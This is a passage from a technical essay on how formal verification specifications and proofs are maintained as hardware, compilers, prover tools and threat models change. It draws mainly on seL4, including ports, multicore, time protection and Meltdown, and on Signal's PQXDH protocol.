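If invariants drive the cost, counting them might help a manager estimate a project in advance. The seL4 team tested a similar measure in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015), which analysed 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) and about 215,000 lines of proof from seL4 and two other large verification projects. Statement size was the number of distinct definitions a lemma's statement depends on, directly or through other definitions. Proof size was the number of lines written to prove the lemma, including the proofs of the lemmas it uses. Within each project, proof size grew with the square of statement size.

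How well the curve fits depends on which definitions are counted. Matichuk explains that engineers often state a lemma in more specific terms than its proof requires. For example, if C is a fact about the kernel that takes 300 definitions to express, the statement "C or not C" counts as large, but it follows in one step from a rule of logic. When all definitions were counted, R² ranged from 0.154 to 0.845 across the six sets of proofs, where 1 would be a perfect fit and 0 would mean that the curve explained nothing. When definitions that a proof never used were left out, the range was 0.73 to 0.937. But the second count is available only once the proof exists, because it requires knowing which definitions the proof used. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, reply that an engineer who knows the field could strike out the irrelevant definitions beforehand.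 That seems plausible for obvious cases, though none of these studies tested it as a forecasting method.

Their 2017 article combines this result with two others from seL4: code length rises in proportion to specification length, and the effort of writing a proof rises in proportion to the proof's length. Together, these suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's length. They caution that the multiplier differed widely between projects and that the three studies did not measure quite the same things. When other researchers looked at some 200 articles in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, the quadratic pattern fitted well in only about 50, although software verification was heavily represented among those 50. The studies also covered only the first writing of proofs and left maintenance for later.

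The recorded changes to seL4 give a crude test of whether the rule extends to maintenance. If effort grew with the square of the kernel's size, adding 37% to the code would require 88% more proof work, since 1.37² is about 1.88. Interrupts and page tables added that much code but took only 32% more proof work. Reply capabilities added 5%, which should have required about 10% more, but took 17%. The rule overestimates the work for interrupts and page tables, which mainly added invariants, and underestimates it for reply capabilities, which broke existing ones. The figures are too rough, and the starting points too uncertain, to refute the rule, but a formula based on size alone doesn't account for whether a change adds invariants or breaks them.

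In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), Heiser doubts that dividing seL4 into modules can reduce the effort of verifying it, because almost everything in the kernel connects to everything else. In theory, if verifying a specification of size S takes effort proportional to S², splitting it into k equal modules reduces the total to k × (S/k)², or S²/k, so ten modules would need a tenth of the effort. Heiser calls this argument vastly oversimplified, since the modules' specifications would add up to more than the original and somebody would still have to prove that the modules work together.

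The practical advice for someone deciding whether to accept a feature is therefore still to ask the engineers. Gerwin Klein (2015) told a member of the developers' mailing list that predicting how much work re-proof will take is "a bit of a black art", and compared it to estimating any software project. Many cases are easy to judge, he wrote, but changing something central might invalidate much of the proof. He added that the team tries to pick changes that suit the way seL4 already works, and that it leaves some new features unverified on an experimental branch until they are ready. Anyone who wants a verified feature that the team has not planned has to provide enough funding for it.

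The recorded costs therefore leave out some of the changes that would have taken a lot of work. The team discusses a change with its verification engineers before committing to it, and some never reach the verified kernel. In 2014, for example, Klein and colleagues could guarantee that seL4 would respond to an interrupt within 481 microseconds, and they estimated that about 60 would be possible if they dropped the requirement to verify the kernel. To reach that speed in the verified kernel, they would have had to let interrupts break into many more of its complex operations and prove extra invariants about the half-finished states in between. They expected most of those invariants to be hard to prove and to take a lot of work, so they accepted the slower response for the time being.

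## When the hardware, compiler or proof tool changes

A verified system's proofs can need rework even when its requirements stay the same. Klein and Kolanski sort the changes that affect seL4's proofs into three dimensions, which are code, proof and technology. Code changes include ports to new processors, features and optimisations. Proof changes include adding a property or tidying an old argument, and technology changes are updates to the prover. These changes are all deliberate, and the team can re-run the checker to see what broke. But an assumption about a chip or a compiler can become false without anyone editing anything or any proof breaking.

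### Ports to new processors

The first seL4 proof covered one architecture, 32-bit Arm. An architecture is the set of instructions and hardware rules that a family of processors shares. People expect seL4 to provide the same isolation between programs on a 64-bit Arm or RISC-V chip, so the requirement R does not change, but parts of the specification must. In the abstract of his talk *Adapting to demand* (2020), Matthew Brecknell, a proof engineer on the project, singles out virtual memory as the part that most needs separating from the rest.

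Virtual memory is the hardware mechanism that gives each program its own address space through page tables. Most operating systems hide the page-table format from programs, but seL4 exposes it because its address spaces are, as Heiser wrote in a March 2026 article, "just a thin wrapper around hardware-defined page tables". Supporting a processor with a different format therefore requires changes to seL4's abstract specification as well as its C code.

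Virtual memory also affects how the kernel reads and writes its own data. The proof assumes that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs, and the team justified this by proving a set of conditions on the kernel's behaviour. According to seL4's list of assumptions, the proof checker does not ensure that this set is complete, so users have to trust that the team missed nothing. For each new architecture, someone who knows the processor has to judge again whether the set is complete.

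The seL4 team handled its first ports by copying all the specifications and proofs and fixing whatever failed. *Architecture Split*, the project's guide for proof engineers, explains that the team gave this up because much of the copied text was nearly identical and every copy needed its own maintenance. The team instead began dividing each file into a generic part and a part for each processor. The generic part may refer to an operation that every processor has, but it may not rely on the operation's definition. Any fact it needs about the operation becomes an assumption that each processor's part has to prove.

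The guide illustrates this with `clearMemoryVM`, an operation whose definition depends on the processor. The generic proofs assume only one equation:

```
clearMemoryVM a b = return ()
```

The equation means that the operation has no effect on the kernel's state in the specification. The Arm file proves the equation in one line from the Arm definition, and every generic theorem that relied on it then holds for Arm. A RISC-V file has to do the same, so porting means proving a list of facts about the new processor. When the team wrote the guide, it had split the abstract specification and its invariants, had only started on the executable specification, and still duplicated many of the later proofs.

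Proofcraft announced seL4's functional correctness on 64-bit Arm on 1 April 2024, integrity on 29 April 2025, and confidentiality, the guarantee against unauthorised reading, on 21 August 2026. Functional correctness came first because the security proofs are about the specification, and they apply to the running code only once a refinement proof connects it to the specification. The seL4 project reported the same order on RISC-V, with a proof about the compiled binary before integrity.

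seL4's confidentiality proof could not simply be carried over from older processors to 64-bit Arm, although the requirement stayed the same. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that the 64-bit Arm kernel has two kinds of object that the security proofs had never covered, one for virtual processors and one for floating-point arithmetic. The processor loads their contents into physical registers, where they may remain after the kernel switches to another program. The proof has to show that the next program cannot learn anything from what remains, which Barry says required new proof techniques.

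Even so, the work was fairly predictable. In 2023 the team expected to prove functional correctness in March 2024, in 2024 it expected to prove integrity in the first quarter of 2025, and in March 2026 Heiser expected a proof of confidentiality by the middle of the year. These forecasts were all right to within about two months, whereas the proof of the mixed-criticality kernel came six years after its forecast date. Steady funding from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre must explain part of the difference, but it also helps that a port starts from a finished proof of nearly the same statement.

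### Ports to new boards

Moving seL4 to another board with the same architecture used to break proofs too, because the specification contained each board's memory regions and device addresses as fixed numbers. Klein (2023) wrote in *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs* that updating the proofs for a new board was usually easy and took a few days to a few weeks of work. The main burden was maintaining a separate version of the proofs for every board, since checking a single version took more than six hours. Only 6 of the 32 supported platforms had verified versions.

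The remedy was to prove the theorem for a range of values. The proof can assume that the kernel's base address is a multiple of some power of two and lies between certain limits. The build system can then check whether a new board's values meet these conditions, without a proof engineer. A year into this work, Klein reported in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) that the share of Arm platforms with verified kernels had risen from 13% to 90%, and that developers had added one new platform with no verification work.

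The build system cannot check whether the numbers match the board. If a developer copies a device's address wrongly from the manual, the wrong address may still satisfy every condition in the proof. In the slides, Klein stresses that people must still validate these values by hand, and suggests that testing on the real board is usually the easier way.

### Several processor cores

The proofs discussed so far cover a kernel running on one processor core. The kernel finishes one piece of work before it starts another, so the proofs can treat each entry into the kernel as a single step from a starting state to a set of possible end states. The rule that made the batching call easy to verify relies on operations running one after the other.

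With two cores, one operation can start while another is halfway through. Suppose two programs on different cores ask the kernel to create objects in the same block of free memory, M:

```
core 1: check that M is free
core 2: check that M is free
core 1: create a thread in M
core 2: create a page table in M
```

Both checks succeed, and the same memory now serves as both a thread and a page table. A program that can change the thread's saved data could then rewrite its own access rights. Each operation is correct when run alone, and its proof remains valid, but the proofs apply only to a machine where this sequence cannot happen.

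*seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) distinguishes a clash between two cores inside the kernel from two other kinds of interference. Programs on different cores can interfere with each other, which the design of the whole system has to address. A program can also change memory while another core is running kernel code, so the proof has to show that the kernel does not depend on memory that programs can alter.

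One solution is a single shared kernel with a lock that admits one core at a time. seL4 has an unverified version that works this way. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports in the seL4 Foundation's 2026 abstracts that the lock can add around 50% overhead to critical kernel operations. Lewis objects that verifying this kernel would require full reasoning about concurrency from the start and would provide no assurance until the proof was finished.

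The team chose the static multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 with its own memory and data structures. The copies never touch each other's data, so each copy's work can again be treated as a single step. Programs on different cores communicate through shared memory and interrupts sent between cores. The interface stays almost the same, but the specification has to describe a new call for sending those interrupts. By 2024 the team had verified the changed code as though it ran on one core.

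The separation between copies must then also be proved. Lewis plans to list the necessary properties, prove them one core at a time, give the specification parameters such as each copy's location in memory, and finally prove functional correctness with all the cores running. That last step requires a richer model. The old model maps a starting state to possible results and end states, and the new one also keeps a trace of the steps in between, including outside interference. Lewis built a prototype designed to reuse as many of the old proofs as possible.

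The design divides memory between the cores in advance, which suits a car or a drone better than a large server. David Cock of Neutrality, which is building a seL4-based platform for servers with hundreds of cores, said in his 2025 summit abstract that overcoming some of the limits may require changes to seL4 itself. In March 2026, Heiser wrote that verification still applied only to a single core and that the multikernel proof was in progress. A customer who switches on a second core today therefore leaves the verified configuration, even though the specification and its proof have not changed.

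### The compiler

The 2009 proof was about C code, as interpreted by a formal model of the C language. The processor runs machine code, which the team produced with GCC, a compiler of several hundred thousand lines. GCC could have a bug, or it could interpret one of C's ambiguous rules differently from the model. D therefore included the assumption that neither problem affected the machine code, which people had to accept without proof.

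The team removed this assumption without verifying GCC. Its tool checks each compiled kernel against the C code it came from, using a method that Nick Spinale of the Colias Group describes in the seL4 Foundation's 2025 abstracts. A verified decompiler turns the machine code into a simple intermediate language, and a verified translator turns the C code into the same language. Automatic solvers then prove that the machine-code version does only what the C version allows.

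The abstract specification did not change, and users got no new feature, but the theorem now extended to the binary. The trusted base no longer included the compiler and linker, but it now included a formal model of Arm's instructions and the solvers' results. Klein and colleagues note that, because of the solvers, the result is strictly speaking not one end-to-end theorem in Isabelle.

Before this, a new release of GCC could have made the assumption false while every proof still passed. Now the tool checks the new binary and either accepts it or fails. A failure may only mean that the solvers cannot handle a new optimisation, in which case an engineer has to improve the tool or choose other compiler settings. But the failure happens before anyone ships the kernel.

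Porting verified code to new hardware can put the compiler back in the trusted base if the new configuration has no proof about the binary. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists such a proof for one 32-bit Arm board. Its entry for 64-bit Arm, written while that architecture's security proofs were still in progress, does not list one.

### Proof tools

A new release of the prover can break a proof even if the theorem, code and specification haven't changed, because a proof script depends on details of the tool. For example, the one-line proof about `clearMemoryVM` has Isabelle simplify the statement using the operation's definition. If a new release renames a fact that a script uses, the script stops with an error. If the simplifier rewrites an expression into a different form than before, the next instruction in a longer script may no longer apply. Verifiers such as Dafny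 and Verus mostly have no script to break, because a solver searches for the proof each time. But a new version of the solver may search in a different order and run out of time on a statement that is still true.

In January 2017, engineers updated one file in seL4's *Confidentiality Proof* because Isabelle2016-1, then the latest release, had renamed constants and facts that the file used. That month and in March, they edited three other files because the team had changed the behaviour of `wp`, its own tool for working out what must hold before a piece of code runs. The engineers mentioned only tools in the commit messages for these four edits.

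Klein and Kolanski warn that such upgrades can break proofs but don't measure how much work the repairs take, so board ports, at days to weeks each, remain the best-measured case of maintenance not prompted by a new requirement. seL4 has more than a million lines of proof, so if an update broke one line in a thousand, engineers would have more than a thousand places to fix. They can reduce the number by writing less specific scripts. Klein and Kolanski recommend, for example, referring to a named collection of facts about sizes instead of one particular fact, so that the scripts don't need editing when that fact changes.

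Proof repairs after a tool update do not change the statement to be proved, so they require no judgement about what the system is for and suit an AI well. However, if the new release has redefined an operation that the specification uses, the same statement now means something different, so somebody should compare the old and new definitions as well as the text.

### An owner and a trigger for each assumption

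In seL4, the remaining risk lies in the areas that the proofs don't cover. The verified code has had no functional correctness defects since 2009, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports small defects in every one of those areas, including hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code, even in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes release 17.0.0 in 2026 as partly the result of an audit of these areas. Anthropic had reported a number of the issues that the release fixed.

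A wrong assumption about hardware can go unnoticed. According to seL4's change log, the kernel used certain instructions for managing the processor's store of recent address translations on two Arm cores, the Cortex-A8 and Cortex-A9, but Arm documents these instructions only for the A8. The hardware apparently ignored them, so no harm resulted. The proof assumes that this part of the code is correct, so the mistake came to light only when someone outside the project reported it. The team also relied on Arm's published instruction timings to analyze the longest time a kernel call can take. Heiser writes that this analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing the timings. The team has since redone it for open-source RISC-V cores.

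Because the checker will not raise the alarm in such cases, each assumption needs a named person and an event that prompts that person to look at it again. For a system built on seL4, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Event that should prompt a review | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|
| The processor behaves as the formal model predicts | A new chip, or a notice of a hardware fault from the manufacturer | The engineer who ported the kernel |
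| The board's addresses are correct | A new board or a revised hardware manual | The developer who adds the board |
| Assembly and boot code are correct | Any edit to them, or a new architecture | Kernel developers, with an outside auditor |
| The compiler follows the C model, where no binary proof exists | A new compiler release or changed settings | Whoever maintains the build |
| The kernel runs on one core | A request for more speed | The team that configures the product |

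The build system can automate some of these reviews, as it did for the conditions on board addresses. It could also withhold the "verified" label from a kernel if someone has enabled a second core. But it cannot determine from a manufacturer's notice about a faulty chip which line of the formal model is now wrong.

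## When the threat model changes

Attackers try to break the assumptions a specification relies on, and they may have abilities that the threat model omits. Defending against a new ability can take more than an extra clause in the specification, because the new property may have a different logical form from the old ones. The seL4 team found this when it set out to prove that programs cannot read each other's data, and is finding it again with attacks that rely on measuring time. The messaging service Signal has revised its protocol to defend against attackers with large quantum computers, though no such attackers exist yet.

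### Integrity

seL4's functional correctness theorem does not mention attackers, and it would hold just as well if the specification let one program overwrite another's memory. To rule that out, the team had to state who may change what.

The statement starts from a policy in the form of a graph. Each node is a subject, meaning a program or a group of programs under one label, and each arrow is a kind of authority that one subject has over another. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) give a small example in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*: S1 may send notifications to S2, and S2 may read memory that belongs to S1 but may not write to it. Roughly, integrity requires the following of every step the system takes:

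```
for every object x:
    x is unchanged,  or  the policy lets the running subject change x
```

A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that in suitable configurations no thread can gain authority. The team finished the integrity and authority confinement proofs in August 2011, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*. Together they took under 10 person-months, according to Matichuk and Murray's *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs*, whereas functional correctness had taken many person-years. The engineers could work on the abstract specification, use the invariants already proved about it, and rely on the refinement proof to carry the result down to the C code. It also helped that integrity, like an invariant, concerns the state before and after a single step.

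### Confidentiality

Proving confidentiality meant assuming a stronger attacker and writing a different kind of statement. The 2013 threat model assumes that all software running on the kernel after start-up is malicious and cooperates to break the policy. The attackers know the whole configuration and all the code, including the kernel's, but not the contents of other partitions (groups of programs that the policy keeps apart). They can run any instructions and make any system calls.

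Suppose S1 holds a secret bit, and after some system calls S2 finds the number 5 in its own memory. Nobody can tell from this one run whether a secret leaked. One has to ask what S2 would have found if the bit had been different and everything else the same. If the answer is still 5, S2 has learned nothing, and if it is 6, the kernel has leaked the bit. The proof therefore takes two states of the system, s and t, that may differ in their secrets, and compares what happens next. For a partition A, the condition on each step is roughly:

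```
if    s and t look the same to A,
and   s and t look the same to the running partition,
      in case the policy lets that partition send information to A,
then  s and t still look the same to A after the step
```

The middle condition allows for permitted flows. If S1 is allowed to send to S2, a message from S1 can change what S2 sees, so the proof compares only runs in which S1 starts in the same state. If S1 is not allowed to send to S2, S1's actions must not affect S2. Theorists call this family of properties noninterference.

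### When open choices hide a leak

The team could not prove this about the abstract specification it had. That specification left the scheduler's choice open. For integrity the open choice did no harm, because whichever thread runs, it can change only what it has authority to change. But consider a badly designed scheduler that looks at a secret bit before it decides:

| Secret bit | What the specification allows | What the leaky kernel does |
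|---|---|---|
| 0 | Run X, run Y, or idle | Runs X |
| 1 | Run X, run Y, or idle | Runs Y |

The kernel satisfies the specification in both rows, so a refinement proof would succeed. Comparing two runs of the specification wouldn't reveal the leak either, because the specification allows the same choices whatever the bit is. Yet X and Y can work out the bit from which of them ran first. Murray and colleagues wanted a version of noninterference that refinement preserves, so that a proof about the specification would also hold for the C code. Any such version has to reject every specification that this leaky kernel satisfies. The specification therefore had to define how the kernel chooses.

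Matichuk and Murray argue that the first specification, though loose, was right for its purpose. Because the team had proved the invariants and integrity for any sensible scheduler, an engineer could change the scheduling rule later without revisiting those proofs. If the specification had fixed the rule from the start, changing the rule might have broken all of them. So the team wanted both a loose specification for the older theorems and a deterministic one, with no open choices, for confidentiality.

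### The extensible specification

The original specification left implementation details open in only three main places: scheduling, the order in which the kernel assigns hardware address-space identifiers, and the order in which it deletes capabilities when a program revokes them. A separate deterministic specification would have duplicated about 98% of the original's 5,500 lines. The team would also have had to prove refinement between the two, use it to transfer thousands of lemmas, and update everything whenever the kernel's interface changed.

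Matichuk and Murray instead made one specification that engineers can fill in at different levels of detail. They explain the method with a toy allocator, which hands out a number from a set of free ones. The loose version picks any free number. A real implementation might keep the free numbers in a list and take the first. The extensible version covers both, and in simplified form it looks like this:

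```
alloc:
    candidates = select(free, more)
    if candidates is empty, or not contained in free:
        candidates = free
    pick any i from candidates
    remove i from free
    more = update(i, more)
    return i
```

`more` is extra state of unspecified type, and `select` and `update` are placeholders. If `select` returns all of `free` and `update` does nothing, the result is the loose allocator. If `more` holds the list [7, 3, 9], `select` returns only 7, and `update` removes 7 from the list, the allocator is deterministic and must return 7.

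The `if` line keeps the old proofs valid because the allocator can still return only a free number, whatever the placeholders contain. Any property of the loose version that does not concern the extra state therefore holds however the placeholders are filled in. The engineers also need one new invariant, that the list and the set contain the same numbers. Without it, the `if` line might replace the list's choice with the whole set, which would leave the choice of number open again.

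To prepare seL4 for a proof of confidentiality, the team changed about 2% of the abstract specification and around 1,000 of the 65,000 lines of proof for integrity, the invariants and related lemmas. These figures date from 2012, when the team was still designing the scheduler, and they understate the total work. The revision eventually took 18.5 person-months, nearly twice the effort of the integrity proof, and that does not include the confidentiality proof itself.

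### Conditions on the configuration

The information-flow proof revealed no leak that the team had to fix in the kernel's code, but it did reveal features that programs must not use across partitions. When one program sends another a message and waits for it to arrive, the sender learns something about the receiver, so information flows in the wrong direction. Experts already knew this, but it was less obvious that deleting a capability can have effects that another partition observes. Murray and colleagues excluded such cases by restricting how people may set up the system. Partitions also may not receive interrupts, so their device drivers must poll for events.

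Each restriction adds to D, the domain assumptions, and anyone who builds a product on seL4 has to meet all the restrictions before the theorem applies. The restriction that developers found difficult was the fixed schedule that divides processor time among the partitions, or domains. It keeps scheduling from leaking information, because what a program does can't affect which domain runs. But developers had to write the schedule as a C file and compile it into the kernel.

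Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic call this arrangement a stop-gap in *Runtime Domain Schedules*, their 2025 proposal to replace it. A static schedule was enough for a customer who had asked for a static system. But changing the schedule changed the kernel and invalidated the verification, so nobody could ship a verified kernel binary and let its users choose their own schedule. Nor could an aircraft use one schedule on the ground and another in the air. In the seL4 forum thread *Multiple Domains Per Thread Proof Impact*, a participant pointed out that an extension to the ARINC 653 avionics standard allows switching between predefined schedules. The reply was that a proof for several schedules would be "quite doable".

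The new design keeps one array and puts several schedules in it, with end markers between them:

```
index:     0         1         2      3         4         5
entry:  (A, 500)  (B, 500)    end   (A, 20)   (B, 20)    end
```

In this example, domains A and B alternate in long slices of 500 timer ticks while the system boots. A program that holds the domain capability then sets the starting index to 3, after which the two alternate in short slices. The kernel must preserve a new invariant that the starting entry is never an end marker, because an empty schedule would leave it with nothing to run. The seL4 (2026) release notes for version 15.0.0, dated 31 March, list the change as one that breaks existing systems.

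The designers picked this version partly because it barely disturbed the proofs. They considered moving the choice of domain out of the kernel entirely but rejected that because the information-flow theorem would not have covered scheduling, and isolation would no longer have been a property of seL4. The theorem had always assumed that no program still holds the domain capability, and the chosen version relies on that assumption to keep the proof valid. If a system keeps a privileged component to switch schedules while it runs, that component can signal to every domain by changing the schedule, so the system's designers have to argue separately that it does not.

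### Meltdown and timing channels

The 2013 theorem covers storage channels, in which one program leaves information somewhere and another picks it up, but not timing channels. Murray and colleagues describe a timing channel in their own scheduler. Because the kernel ignores interrupts while it works, a partition that makes a system call just before its time slice ends can run over, and the next partition starts late. They knew of ways to close this channel but left it open because the acceptable loss of speed depends on where the system will run.

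In January 2018, researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that use timing to get at secrets in memory. Meltdown works on most of the Intel processors made since 2010, under any major operating system, and involves no software bug. The steps are roughly these:

1. The attacker's program reads an address in the kernel's memory, which it has no permission to read.
2. The processor works ahead before it has finished checking permission, and briefly uses the forbidden value.
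3. In that brief time the program uses the value to choose which of 256 locations in its own memory to load.
4. The processor notices the violation and discards the results, but the chosen location stays in the cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data.
5. The program times a read of each location. The fast one gives away the value.

At the time, seL4's confidentiality theorem covered only Arm, so Meltdown did not contradict any theorem about the x86 kernel's secrecy. The kernel was still exposed, because page permissions no longer kept a program from reading kernel memory. According to the release notes (seL4, 2018), version 9.0.0, released in April 2018, keeps only a small part of the kernel mapped while a program runs on 64-bit x86, so a program using Meltdown can read little kernel memory. Users can switch this off if their processor is not vulnerable. The release also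 protected the kernel against Spectre by default, but users had to enable further options to stop programs from using Spectre on each other.

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, use Spectre to show how a newly discovered attack can make a valid proof unreliable. Their example is a line of C that reads an array element only if the index is within bounds. One could prove, in a reasonable model of the cache, that this line affects only the parts of the cache that its own variables can occupy. The proof would still be valid after Spectre's disclosure in January 2018, but nobody should rely on its conclusion, because real processors may read beyond the array before they finish checking the index. They add that next year's model may have to include another feature that nobody is considering now. People outside the field tend not to see that a proof depends on its model in this way. In February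 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable".

### Time protection

Fixing one attack at a time leaves the covert channel in place. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) considers isolation in space solved by seL4's proofs and proposes that operating systems also enforce isolation in time. Heiser (2018) argued in a lecture that enforcing isolation in time would remove the covert channels that Meltdown and Spectre exploits depend on.

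No program may find traces of another program in the hardware. Large caches can be divided so that each domain's memory uses its own part. The caches and other structures inside a processor core are too small to divide, so the kernel has to clear them whenever it switches domains. Clearing takes longer if the previous program left more behind, so the time it takes can also reveal information about that program. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time before it lets the next domain start.

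Ge and colleagues built this into seL4 and measured it. It worked where the processor offered the necessary instructions, but every x86 and Arm platform they tried lacked some of them. For example, x86 had no way to clear the innermost cache without clearing all the others (Sison, 2026, *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*). Software can try to push old data out by loading new data, but the group found it infeasible to prove that this works without knowing exactly how the cache decides what to evict. Time protection therefore depends on a new contract between hardware and software, which formally becomes part of D. Working with ETH Zürich, the group now has an experimental RISC-V processor that meets the contract, including a single instruction that clears the core's state and waits for a set time.

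The abstract specification also had to change, since it described what a system call does to the kernel's objects but not which memory addresses the kernel touches. Around 2023 the group planned to have the specification record every address touched, and to prove that all of them belong to the current domain. But many existing proofs depend on some operation leaving the state unchanged, and with this record even an operation that only reads changed the state, because it added to the record. That happened in more than 125 places. Sison's talk *Where are we with Time Protection* (2026) reports over 685 broken proofs, on top of those the group had already repaired. About 245 of them concerned the kernel's invariants, 94 access control and 346 information flow. The plan also had a problem at the lower levels, where the executable specification and the C code touch addresses that the abstract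 specification does not mention.

The group then gave up the record and stated the property differently. *Updating L4v Invariants to Aid Time Protection Proofs* (Nair, 2025) formulates an invariant that any kernel object accessible to a domain refers only to memory accessible to that domain. The kernel reaches objects by following references, so if no reference leads outside the domain's memory, the kernel stays within it. Nothing extra changes while an operation runs, and the old statements remain true. According to the abstract of Sison's talk, this change removed the main cause of the breakages. An AI might eventually have repaired all 685 proofs, but the repairs would have supported a specification that the group no longer wanted. The remedy came from people reconsidering how to state the property.

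In September 2026 the group was still proving the invariant for the whole abstract specification, and an honours student had begun connecting it to the C code. These proofs cover only domains that do not communicate. One-way communication can also leak information in the reverse direction. If T may only read a buffer that S writes, T's reads can still push S's data out of a shared cache, and S can notice the delay. Copying the data between separate buffers closes this channel but adds about 19 to 34% overhead per page. The group has begun building faster mechanisms on the new RISC-V hardware but has not yet verified them. Until all this work is finished, seL4's confidentiality theorem has the same gap on every processor.

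### Signal and a future quantum attacker

Cryptographers revise specifications to protect against attackers who are still years away. Signal's older handshake, X3DH, lets two people agree on a secret key by combining several Diffie–Hellman exchanges. Its security depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has such a computer, but an attacker can record encrypted conversations today and decrypt them once somebody does. The threat model now includes this attacker, though the requirement that messages stay private is the same.

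In 2023 Signal published a replacement called PQXDH. It adds a shared secret, SS, from a key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM), a method by which one person uses another's public key to send them a random secret. The KEM is Kyber, whose designers built it to resist quantum computers. The session key mixes both ingredients:

```
session key = KDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ SS)
```

The function KDF turns its inputs into one key, and the bars mean that the inputs are joined end to end. An attacker who later breaks the Diffie–Hellman parts still lacks SS.

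In *Formal verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum key agreement protocol for end-to-end secure messaging*, Bhargavan, Jacomme, Kiefer and Schmidt (2024) checked the written protocol with two tools. ProVerif searches for attacks while treating the cryptography as perfect, and CryptoVerif builds proofs from stated assumptions about the cryptography. They found weaknesses in the document that attackers could not exploit in the Signal app. For example, a user signs both Diffie–Hellman public keys and KEM public keys, and the document did not require the two to be encoded differently, so an attacker might have passed off one kind of key as the other. The app encodes them differently, which prevents this attack.

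The other main problem was that the usual definition of KEM security does not tie the secret to a particular public key. An attacker who had stolen one of Bob's private KEM keys might therefore get Alice to use the matching public key, recover the secret, and wrap it again for another of Bob's keys. Alice and Bob would then agree on a session key that the KEM no longer protected, even though the KEM key Bob used was safe. Kyber prevents this by mixing the public key into the secret. Bhargavan and colleagues defined the missing property and proved that Kyber has it. They then worked with Signal's designers to revise the written specification and verified each change.

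In this case the code was safer than its specification. A programmer who followed the old document faithfully but used a different KEM could have produced a vulnerable app. AI systems have begun to write proofs about a separate question, whether Signal's own code follows the document. The new document still deliberately excludes one attacker. Signal states that PQXDH relies on the discrete logarithm problem for authentication, so someone with a quantum computer during the handshake could impersonate a user.

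### Hardness assumptions

A proof like this one shows that anyone who breaks the protocol could also solve one of a few mathematical problems, and it assumes that those problems are too hard to solve in practice. Nobody has proved that assumption. People accept it because many experts have tried to solve the problems and failed, but that evidence can go out of date even if the protocol, its specification and its code don't change.

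On 5 December 2026 the threat model changed for some algorithms. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They are withholding the methods and did not name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American post-quantum standards are unaffected. Both companies nevertheless brought forward their own move to those standards, to the first half of 2027. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and that the discovery concerns algorithms now in use. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard.

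If a proof assumes that one of the affected problems is hard, its theorem is still valid but no longer protects anybody. Maintainers cannot yet find out whether their proofs are among these, but they can list the algorithms each theorem depends on, so that they know which theorems to check when the affected problems are named. For PQXDH, the consequences would depend on which half of the design had weakened. Kyber, one half, is the basis of one of the unaffected standards. If the Diffie–Hellman half were weak, SS would still protect recorded conversations, but Signal would have to reconsider its decision to leave authentication for later.

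## Why some specifications need revising more often than others

Two teams can revise their specifications at very different rates even if their software changes equally often, because the specifications cover different amounts of what the software does. Go back to the document store before anyone could share documents, and suppose its owners had three candidate specifications for `read`, each adding something to the one before:

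- Safety: `read` never crashes and never touches memory outside its own.
- "Only when": in addition, a read succeeds only when the reader owns the document.
- "Exactly when": in addition, a read by the owner always succeeds.

| | Safety | "Only when" | "Exactly when" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug: anyone can read anything | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Bug: nobody can read anything | Missed | Missed | Caught |
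| Request: colleagues can read shared documents | No edit | Edit | Edit |
| Request: owners can read only in office hours | No edit | No edit | Edit |

A stricter specification catches at least as many bugs as a looser one and needs revising at least as often, because a checker rejects any program that violates the specification, whether the cause is a bug or a new feature. If specification A requires everything that B requires and more, then A rejects every program that B rejects. A therefore catches every bug that B catches, and any new feature that forces an edit to B also forces an edit to A.

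This argument compares two specifications of the same program, so it doesn't show how often people ask for changes, which differs a lot between programs. For that we need the records of long-lived systems, which are patchy. Chechik, Kang and colleagues observe in *Specification Engineering*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, that researchers have paid relatively little attention to maintaining specifications as requirements evolve. The projects below also counted different things, some recording repairs to proofs and others new features or lines of text.

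### Safety properties

Tools can supply ready-made safety properties. Kani, a checker for Rust programs, looks by default for problems such as arithmetic overflow. Delmas (2026), in *Kani*, presents this as a way to start with a lot of automation and little annotation, and add stronger properties later.

These rules aren't specific to any product, so a new feature doesn't change them. The document store could gain sharing, archives and access for auditors without anyone editing "never touches memory outside its own". People do have to edit the description of valid inputs. For example, a routine that copies n bytes is safe only if both blocks of memory have room for n bytes. A developer who adds a parameter to the routine also has to write down what it may assume about that parameter. A programmer who knows the code can usually do this. Tautschnig and Tuttle describe four years of proving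 properties of C programs at Amazon, including boot loaders, hypervisors and encryption code, and report that the company's developers were increasingly writing their own specifications.

Specifications like these suit code that changes quickly. The Rust standard library has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook contrasts the library with 32 deployed verified systems from a survey, the largest of which covered hundreds of thousands of lines and needed dedicated teams of experts. But a safe program can still be useless or harmful. For example, the document store that showed Carla David's payslips did not crash or misuse memory.

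### Cryptographic standards

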